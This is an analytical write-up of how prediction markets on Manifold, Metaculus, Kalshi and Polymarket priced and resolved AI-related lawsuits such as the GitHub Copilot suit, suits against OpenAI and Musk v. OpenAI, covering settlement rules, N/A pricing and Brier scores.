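Traders improved these rules in the comments. One asked how the market would resolve if the companies settled and retrained Copilot only on code they had a licence to use. Kaufman agreed that this should count as YES and edited the description, so "Copilot" now covers only versions trained without licences. A label beside Kaufman's comments shows a NO position at the time, so the edit made Kaufman's own bet less likely to win.

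Another trader noted that people who upload code to GitHub accept terms that let the company use it to improve its services. A court could rule that training needs a licence but that GitHub already had one through those terms. GitHub would win the suit, but the market's wording would suggest a YES resolution. Kaufman doubted the argument would work in court, since many people upload code that others wrote. The market's rules still don't cover this outcome.

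In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the companies on the programmers' claim that Copilot stripped the attribution from their code. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the attribution, so it does not "remove or alter" anything. The ruling should not resolve the market, because the appeal did not cover the claim that GitHub broke the programmers' licences.

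The deadline is now the bigger problem for Kaufman's market. The market resolves N/A if the suit is still unresolved after five years, in 2027, and a final ruling "after appeals" by then looks unlikely. If it resolves YES or NO, the most likely reason is a settlement or a withdrawn suit, and GitHub has little reason to give up Copilot in either case. So the 10% is weak evidence about whether training on code requires a licence, which is the question Kaufman wanted to ask.

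Manifold's *Midjourney lawsuit damages above how much?* covers a suit that Disney and Universal filed in June 2025 against the image generator Midjourney. Settlements count at their full value, but if the parties keep the amount private, the market resolves N/A. On 13 July 2025 it had nine traders and Ṁ201 of volume. Traders put the chance of damages above $1 million at 60%, above $50 million at 54%, above $100 million at 45%, above $250 million at 33% and above $500 million at 10%. The description ends with a second, apparently machine-written set of criteria, headed "AI Slop", which does not mention private settlements. The chart of 29 August 2026 still listed this case as pending too.

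Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025) treats settlement as a separate outcome. On 3 October 2025, its five forecasters gave 33% to a settlement and 20% to a court win of at least $50 million. These add up to 53%, close to Manifold's 54% for the same threshold, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the two figures are comparable only if every settlement would be public and above $50 million.

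Lars Doucet's market *Will the legality of AI training on copyrighted works be settled* uses "settled" in a different sense. The market required a law or court ruling before 2026 establishing that training as practised by a major AI project infringes copyright. Organisations such as the Motion Picture Association or Disney had to have played a prominent part in it, and the public consensus, which Doucet would judge "in my sole opinion", had to be that this lobby got most of what it wanted.

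That market stood at 25% on 12 July 2025, with 21 traders. This looks far too high, because less than six months remained and Alsup and another California judge had both ruled for AI companies on training a few weeks earlier. The Anthropic settlement could not support a YES resolution either. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only claims about the past acquisition and copying of their books, and the agreement set no rule for other companies. The market should have resolved NO at the end of 2025, but its result is unknown.

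The user adk put several suits into one Manifold market, *Which of the following lawsuits will prevail against OpenAI?*, where each answer resolves separately. An answer resolves YES if the plaintiffs win a judgment, NO if OpenAI wins one or the court dismisses the suit, and N/A if the suit is settled or voluntarily dismissed. On 19 April 2026, the market had 13 traders, and the Authors Guild's suit stood at 39%, the writer Sarah Silverman's at 32% and the writer Michael Chabon's at 33%. All three suits are now part of the combined litigation before Judge Stein in New York, along with the New York Times case.

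### The same settlement under eight rules

Suppose each of these suits ended in a public $1.5 billion settlement before any court ruled on liability. The defendant would admit nothing and keep running its product unchanged.

| Market | What the result depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foster, Anthropic | A court order to pay $1 billion in damages | NO |
| Imuli, Andersen claim 1 | Proof of infringement in court | N/A |
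| Kaufman, GitHub Copilot | Whether Copilot stops within six months | NO |
| adk, suits against OpenAI | A judgment for either side | N/A |
| Doucet, copyright lobby | A law or ruling against AI training | NO, unless one follows before the deadline |
| Midjourney damages | The amount, if public | YES at every threshold |
| Soli, New York Times | A court win or substantial concessions | YES |
| Mowshowitz, New York Times | A separate answer for each outcome | YES on "settles", NO on "OpenAI wins via an outright verdict" |

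Most of these rules are reasonable for the question their creators had in mind. Kaufman wanted to know about licences for training data, and a payment that leaves Copilot running doesn't show that Copilot needs a licence. But the differences between the rules aren't clear from the markets' titles. "Succeed", "prevail" and "win" seem to mean the same thing, and a plaintiff who received $1.5 billion would presumably claim to have done all three.

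### What a price means when settlements are cancelled

A trader who buys a YES share at price q gains 1 − q if the market resolves YES and loses q if it resolves NO. If it resolves N/A, the trader gets the money back. The bet breaks even when

P(YES) × (1 − q) = P(NO) × q

which gives

q = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

The price is the chance that the plaintiffs win given that a court decides the case. It leaves out the chance of a settlement, so it can be far from their overall chance of winning.

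The same forecast for a case can produce different prices, depending on how a market treats settlements. Suppose traders agree that the plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning in court, the defendant has a 30% chance of winning, and the case has a 60% chance of settling. If settlements count as YES, the price should be 70%. If they count as NO, as in Foster's market, it should be 10%. If they resolve N/A, it should be 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%.

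The chance that the artists prove their claim in court is Imuli's 18% multiplied by the chance that a court decides the claim at all. One trader commented that there was "maybe a 10% chance it settles", which would put the artists' chance at about 16%. A 60% chance of settlement would put it at about 7%. The market doesn't estimate the chance of settlement, so readers have to get that elsewhere.

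On 19 April 2026, the Authors Guild's suit stood at 39% in adk's market and the New York Times's stood at 79% in Soli's, although both cases are before the same judge and raise similar arguments. Settlement could explain the difference, because Soli's market also resolves YES if the case settles. If the chance of winning in court is 39% in both cases, a plausible 66% chance of settlement would account for the whole gap (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.39 ≈ 0.79). This is only a rough check, because the plaintiffs differ and hardly anyone trades in adk's market.

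N/A rules also tend to remove the plaintiffs' best cases, because a defendant facing a strong claim has more reason to settle. In Bartz, which settled, Alsup thought the authors had "a strong case on the downloading", and an answer on the case would have resolved N/A under adk's rules. A low price under such a rule may therefore mean that the plaintiffs' claims are weak, or that only their weaker claims would reach a judgment.

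N/A rules also weaken the incentive to correct a price. Suppose a trader is sure a price is 10 points too high. A 60% chance of cancellation cuts the expected profit on each share from Ṁ0.10 to Ṁ0.04, and the trader's mana may be tied up for years whether or not the market is cancelled.

### Neglected answers in adk's market

The first problem in adk's market came from P.M. v. OpenAI, a privacy suit filed in 2023. The plaintiffs withdrew it in September, and adk resolved its answer NO, as the description then required. adk later called this "suboptimal", because the case had "probably just ended up as a settlement", and changed the rule so that future voluntary dismissals would resolve N/A.

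The new rule refunds traders when a plaintiff withdraws a suit, instead of resolving the answer NO. This is better, because plaintiffs who accept a private payment often just withdraw, and outsiders can't tell this from giving up. But YES holders on P.M. v. OpenAI had already lost mana that the new rule would have returned. The change also altered the bet for traders who already held positions on the remaining answers.

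The answer for Walters v. OpenAI was more plainly neglected. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for libel in Georgia over false statements that ChatGPT had produced about him. An earlier copy from Manifold shows the answer at 30% on 6 April 2025. In May 2025 the Georgia court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, so the answer should resolve NO under adk's rules. Eleven months later, on 19 April 2026, it was still open at 30%.

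A NO share cost about Ṁ0.70 and should have paid Ṁ1 as soon as adk resolved the answer. Traders only had to look up a decision that was almost a year old. But the volume of the whole market grew only from Ṁ238 to Ṁ348 between the two copies. The prices for Silverman and Chabon did not change either, so there is no reason to think anyone had reconsidered them. It is not known whether adk has since closed the Walters answer.

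The next dispute may be over the Silverman and Chabon answers. Each answer covers "one case in a single court", and adk listed both suits under the federal court in northern California, but they have since moved to New York. If Stein enters judgment there, adk will have to decide whether that is the same case or a further proceeding that needs its own answer.

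## Musk v. OpenAI: from a withdrawn suit to a jury verdict

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He has sued it twice for becoming a for-profit business, and Manifold users ran markets on both suits.

### The suit Musk withdrew

In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California state court for breach of contract and fiduciary duty. On Manifold, the user Sketchy created the market *What will be the outcome of the Elon Musk vs. OpenAI lawsuit?*, which drew 176 traders. Only one of its six answers could win: Musk drops the suit, the court dismisses it, Musk wins a verdict, OpenAI wins a verdict, the parties settle in Musk's favor, or they settle in OpenAI's favor.

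If the parties settled but kept the terms secret, Sketchy would wait at least six months for details and then resolve each of the two settlement answers to 50%. "Settled in favor of OpenAI" therefore had some value even to traders who thought Musk would never pay OpenAI, because each share would pay Ṁ0.50 if the terms stayed secret. One trader called that answer "massively undervalued" and asked whether people really believed there was only about a 6% chance of a confidential settlement. The trader probably got 6% by doubling the answer's price, which would put the price near 3%.

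Another trader argued that Musk had no standing, the legal right to bring the claim. The trader said that a section of the California Corporations Code did not let donors sue a charity and that courts had generally dismissed such cases. A label beside the comment shows a purchase of Ṁ306. OpenAI had also announced that it would ask the court to dismiss every claim. But Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, before any ruling on standing, so "Case dismissed by court" lost whether or not the case was weak.

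Sketchy resolved the market to "Dropped by Elon Musk" the same day. Plaintiffs sometimes withdraw a suit because they have secretly settled, as adk suspected in P.M. v. OpenAI, and Sketchy's own rule for secret settlements required a six-month wait. The quick resolution did no harm here, because Musk sued again within two months, which he is unlikely to have done after settling.

The page shows a final price of 97% for the winning answer, but traders had already posted news of the withdrawal by then. No copy of the page from before 11 June has turned up, so it is not known whether traders expected the withdrawal.

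### The federal suit

Musk filed the second suit in federal court on 5 August 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. Two main claims remained when the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The first was breach of charitable trust, based on Musk's argument that his donations had created a trust that obliged OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had profited unfairly from his contributions. Musk wanted about $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit structure, according to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026).

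Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a possible remedies phase. The jury in the first phase was advisory, so the final decision was hers. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations gave him three years to sue. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports the jury's finding that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021.

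The two sides disagreed about what Musk knew and when, a reporter who covered the trial told Bennett and Holmes on PBS NewsHour, so a judge could not simply check the deadline before the trial. Musk testified that he had been too busy to follow OpenAI's changes closely and had read only the first page of some documents it sent him.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding at once. The claims, including the one against Microsoft, were "dismissed as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Musk said he would. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the changes is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. It is not known whether Musk has filed the appeal.

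### Four markets on 9 May

Copies of four Manifold markets survive from 9 May, nine days before the verdict. The one with the most traders, 173, was *Outcome of Musk v OpenAI?*, a single-winner market created by the user bens, who promised not to bet. "Full defense win" stood at 39%, a Musk win with money only at 24%, a Musk win with changes to OpenAI's structure at 8%, a settlement at 24%, and "Mistrial, dismissal, or other procedural resolution" at 4%.

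Deckard's yes/no market on Manifold, *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?*, had 50 traders and stood at 47%. A YES required Musk to win at least one material claim and obtain "meaningful damages or injunctive relief". The rules listed contract, fraud, fiduciary duty and unjust enrichment claims, but not breach of charitable trust, one of the two claims that went to trial. A win on that claim alone could have led to a dispute over how the market should resolve.

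Deckard's 47% looks high compared with bens's market, where the two kinds of Musk win add up to 32%. Under Deckard's rules, a settlement could apparently also count if it was a material victory for Musk, but more than 60% of the possible settlements would have had to qualify to account for the 15-point gap. A court filing a few days earlier had shown that Musk approached Brockman about a settlement just before the trial, which would be surprising if he were about to extract a large payment.

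The user Gen ran an independent-answer market, Manifold's *Musk v. openAI trial prop bets [add answers]*, which had 95 traders. They put the chance of a defense win at 46%, damages above $10 billion at 29%, restrictions on OpenAI's licensing deal with Microsoft at 20%, a return to nonprofit control at 14% and the removal of an executive at 10%.

These prices are also hard to reconcile with those in bens's market. A court order restricting the Microsoft license would count there as structural relief, and all structural relief together stood at 8%. Gen's rules also counted public settlements, so 20% was possible, but only if about half of the settlements priced in bens's market rewrote OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The 29% for damages above $10 billion is almost as high as bens's 32% for any Musk win in court. Traders would have had to think that nearly every win would bring damages that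 large, or that Musk might get a huge settlement.

Some of Gen's answers were about the trial itself, such as "Someone cries on the stand" at 32%. But the description, which carries a note that AI generated it, allows a YES only for something that the court explicitly orders or that a public settlement includes as a binding term. Read literally, a witness crying on the stand would not be enough for that answer to resolve YES.

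HexNest's Manifold market, *Will Elon Musk and OpenAI announce a settlement in their federal lawsuit*, stood at 17%, with five traders and a total volume of Ṁ92. An earlier copy from Manifold shows it at 18% with two traders on 19 April, before the trial and the news of Musk's approach to Brockman. The deadline is "before July 1" in the title but the end of 1 July in the rules. The price was below the 24% for a settlement in bens's market, which makes sense because that market had no such deadline, but a single small bet could have created or removed the difference.

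### What the verdict should have done to each market

| Market | Stored price on 9 May 2026 | Result its rules support |
|---|---|---|
| bens | "Full defense win" 39%, procedural resolution 4% | One of these two, depending on how bens reads the rules |
| Deckard | Musk wins, 47% | NO, either at once or after an appeal |
| Gen | Defense win, 46% | YES |
| Gen | Damages above $10 billion, 29% | NO |
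| HexNest | Settlement, 17% | NO, unless the parties settled by 1 July |

No later copies of these markets have turned up, so their actual resolutions are unknown.

Deckard's market was to close on 31 May, but its result depends on the jury's verdict "and any subsequent appeals that reach final judgment", and an appeal can easily take a year or more. Closing a market stops trading without declaring a result, so if Deckard waited for an appeal, traders would be unable to sell and their mana would stay locked up. Deckard could also have resolved the market NO in May because no appeal existed yet, and then faced complaints if Musk later won one. The rules of bens's market avoid this by using the trial court's outcome even if an appeals court later changes it.

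It is harder to say which answer won in bens's market. The outcome on 18 May fits "Full defense win" well, which bens defined as a finding of no liability on either claim, with OpenAI's structure and leadership unaffected. But it may also fit the procedural answer, which bens defined as a case that ends "without a merits determination", because the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust.

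Musk preferred the second description. He wrote that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality", a phrase The Ringer (2026) mocked, arguing that a procedural rule can still be important. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation and supported neither side's spin, told Local News Matters that "the whole thing ended on a calendar". The title of the procedural answer also includes the word "dismissal".

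"Full defense win" is still the better choice. The examples bens gave of a procedural ending were a mistrial, a successful motion to dismiss and a voluntary withdrawal, which would all end the case without a verdict on the defendants' liability. The defendants here went to trial, raised a defense that depended on disputed facts, and won. US federal courts also generally treat a dismissal for lateness as a judgment on the merits when deciding whether a plaintiff can sue again. Most people who bought "Full defense win" presumably thought they were betting that OpenAI would win the trial.

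A holder of the procedural answer would have had a fair complaint, though, and a lot to gain by making it, since a share bought at Ṁ0.04 would pay Ṁ1. One trader, probably referring to this answer, had already told bens that a price of 4% "seems low to me".

The other creators avoided the problem by treating both kinds of defeat alike. Deckard's market resolves NO for either a procedural dismissal or a defense verdict, and Gen's "Defense win" includes any dismissal. Even Sketchy's 2024 rules would have handled this verdict more easily, because they defined a verdict for OpenAI as a ruling against Musk on all claims and did not list lateness as a reason for dismissal.

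### Scoring the prices in bens's market

For a market with several answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the prices. It therefore runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means complete confidence in a wrong answer, and not from 0 to 1 as on Manifold's calibration page. These are the scores for the prices of 9 May:

| Answer | Stored price | Squared error if "Full defense win" is correct | Squared error if "procedural resolution" is correct |
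|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense win | 39% | 0.372 | 0.152 |
| Musk win, money only | 24% | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Musk win, structural relief | 8% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Settlement | 24% | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Procedural resolution | 4% | 0.002 | 0.922 |
| Total | | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Giving each answer 20% would score 0.80 either way. So the traders did much better than chance if bens chose the first answer and much worse if bens chose the second, even though the prices and the events in court would be the same.

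Merging the two answers into a single "Musk loses without a settlement", which stood at 43%, avoids the dispute and gives the market a score of 0.45. How good that looks depends on the comparison. A forecaster who gave 25% to each of the four resulting answers would score 0.75, much worse than the market. One who gave 20% to each of the five original answers would have 40% on the merged answer and score 0.48, almost as well as the market. The prices of 9 May therefore contained some information about the verdict, but it is hard to say how much.

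The market's forecast had looked a little better a few days earlier. A comment that appears to date from 5 May lists "Full defense win" at 45%, a settlement at 27%, a Musk win with money only at 14%, and the remaining two answers at 7% each. Those prices score 0.40 if "Full defense win" is correct. By 9 May traders had moved ten points toward a Musk win with money only, an outcome the jury never got as far as considering.

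### Kalshi and Polymarket

Two real-money platforms ran markets on the same case. According to the rules shown on Solflare's *Will Elon win his case against OpenAI?*, Kalshi's contract resolves to Yes if the court "sides with" Musk before 2027. Those rules do not mention settlements. Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, gave its market the same title as Deckard's but far more detailed rules, which Orrery's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* reproduces. A settlement with a disclosed net payment to Musk counts as Yes, while a secret settlement normally counts as No. Appeals don't affect the outcome. The market also resolves to No if the case ends without a substantive judgment, unless the defendants drop all their claims against Musk, so Polymarket did not need to decide whether lateness was a procedural matter.

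Kalshi's price rose from 40% on 4 March to around 60% when the trial began. Gallagher reported that it fell about eight points in a few hours to 53.5% on 28 April, Musk's first day on the stand. By 2 May it was about 34%, according to Briefs' *Musk's Odds Of Beating OpenAI Just Dropped 20 Points On Kalshi* (2026), which also cites Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz's view that traders were following the press coverage. The price recovered to 40% by 6 May. On 15 May, the day after closing arguments, it fell 13 points to 21% (Octagon AI, 2026).

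| Period | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold (Deckard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 May 2026 | 40% (6 May) | 43% (12 May) | 47% (9 May) |
| 15 to 18 May 2026 | 21% (15 May) | 25% (18 May, before the verdict) | no stored copy |

The 43% comes from Struct, which counted 2,149 traders on Polymarket's market, more than forty times as many as on Deckard's. The dates in each row don't match exactly, which limits the comparison because the price could move 13 points in a day. Comparing Deckard's 47% from 9 May with the 21% or 25% from just before the verdict would be worse, because the traders behind those later prices had heard the closing arguments, which came after 9 May.

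Even the first row does not show that Kalshi was the better forecaster. Its 40% was closest to the result because it was the lowest price and Musk lost. If the jury had sided with Musk, the ranking would have reversed. If Musk's true chance had been 47%, a platform at 40% would still have scored better than one at 47% in 53% of cases, because Musk would have lost that often. The platforms also priced different events. A large public settlement could have produced a Yes on Polymarket and perhaps on Deckard's market, but Kalshi's short rule does not make clear whether it would have counted. Ranking the platforms would require many cases, with matching rules and prices from the same hour.

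The difference was larger for damages. Improve the News Foundation's *Will Elon Musk Win in Court Against OpenAI?* (2026) lists a Polymarket price of 16% on 8 May for Musk winning at least $10 billion, compared with 29% in Gen's market a day later. The wording may explain part of the gap. Gen's answer included money "funneled back to the non-profit", which is where Musk wanted it to go. Polymarket's rule, which Orrery also reproduces, requires that Musk "is awarded or receives" the money, so a cautious trader might have doubted that a payment to OpenAI's nonprofit would count. Thirteen points is a lot to explain this way, and Gen's price was probably too high.

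On 3 June, more than two weeks after the verdict, Polymarket's $10 billion market still stood at 1.3%, according to ClearMarket's *Will Elon Musk win a $10 billion or larger settlement*. Betting against it would have earned about 1.3% by the end of December, so traders had little reason to tie up money for seven months.

Volume on Polymarket's main market also grew after most of the uncertainty was gone. It rose from $441,200 on the morning of the verdict to $915,000 in July, as listed by Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* If the two sites count volume the same way, more than half of the trading happened on or after the day of the verdict. Neither Kalshi's nor Polymarket's declared result was found, but under the natural reading of both markets' rules, the result is No.

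### Automated traders

Automated accounts, marked with a robot symbol, wrote several of the comments on these Manifold markets. One such account bet Ṁ44 on NO in Deckard's market at the start of the trial and put Musk's chance at about 20%. Eight days later it raised its estimate to 35%.

Most of the reasons the account posted for raising its estimate of Musk's chances favored OpenAI. It noted that the judge had dismissed Musk's fraud claims, that the remaining claims would have to meet a higher standard, and that OpenAI's statute of limitations defense had become stronger. As evidence that Musk had known about OpenAI's plans, it mentioned his own early proposals for a for-profit structure and a 2020 tweet about Microsoft's influence. The jury decided the case on similar grounds. The dismissal of the fraud claims also wasn't new, since the account dated it to 24 April, before its first estimate,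 though that estimate had still counted fraud among the live claims.

If Deckard's market resolved NO, the original 20% was a better forecast than 35%, and both were closer to the result than the market's 47%. The account could have pushed the price down by buying more NO, but it didn't because its Ṁ477 position was already above its own limit for a single market. The market had about Ṁ1,000 of liquidity, so that limit may have kept the price several points higher.

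An account called CalibratedGhosts, which described itself as a group of agents running on Claude, posted a long analysis of bens's market and said it held no position there. It judged most of the prices reasonable, calling 45% for a full defense win "well-anchored" and 27% for a settlement "in the right zone", but suggested that a settlement might be underpriced because Musk had tried to settle just before the trial. The settlement price instead fell to 24% by 9 May, and the case went to a verdict. The analysis covered whether Musk's donations had created a trust and how reluctant courts are to restructure companies, but not the statute of limitations.
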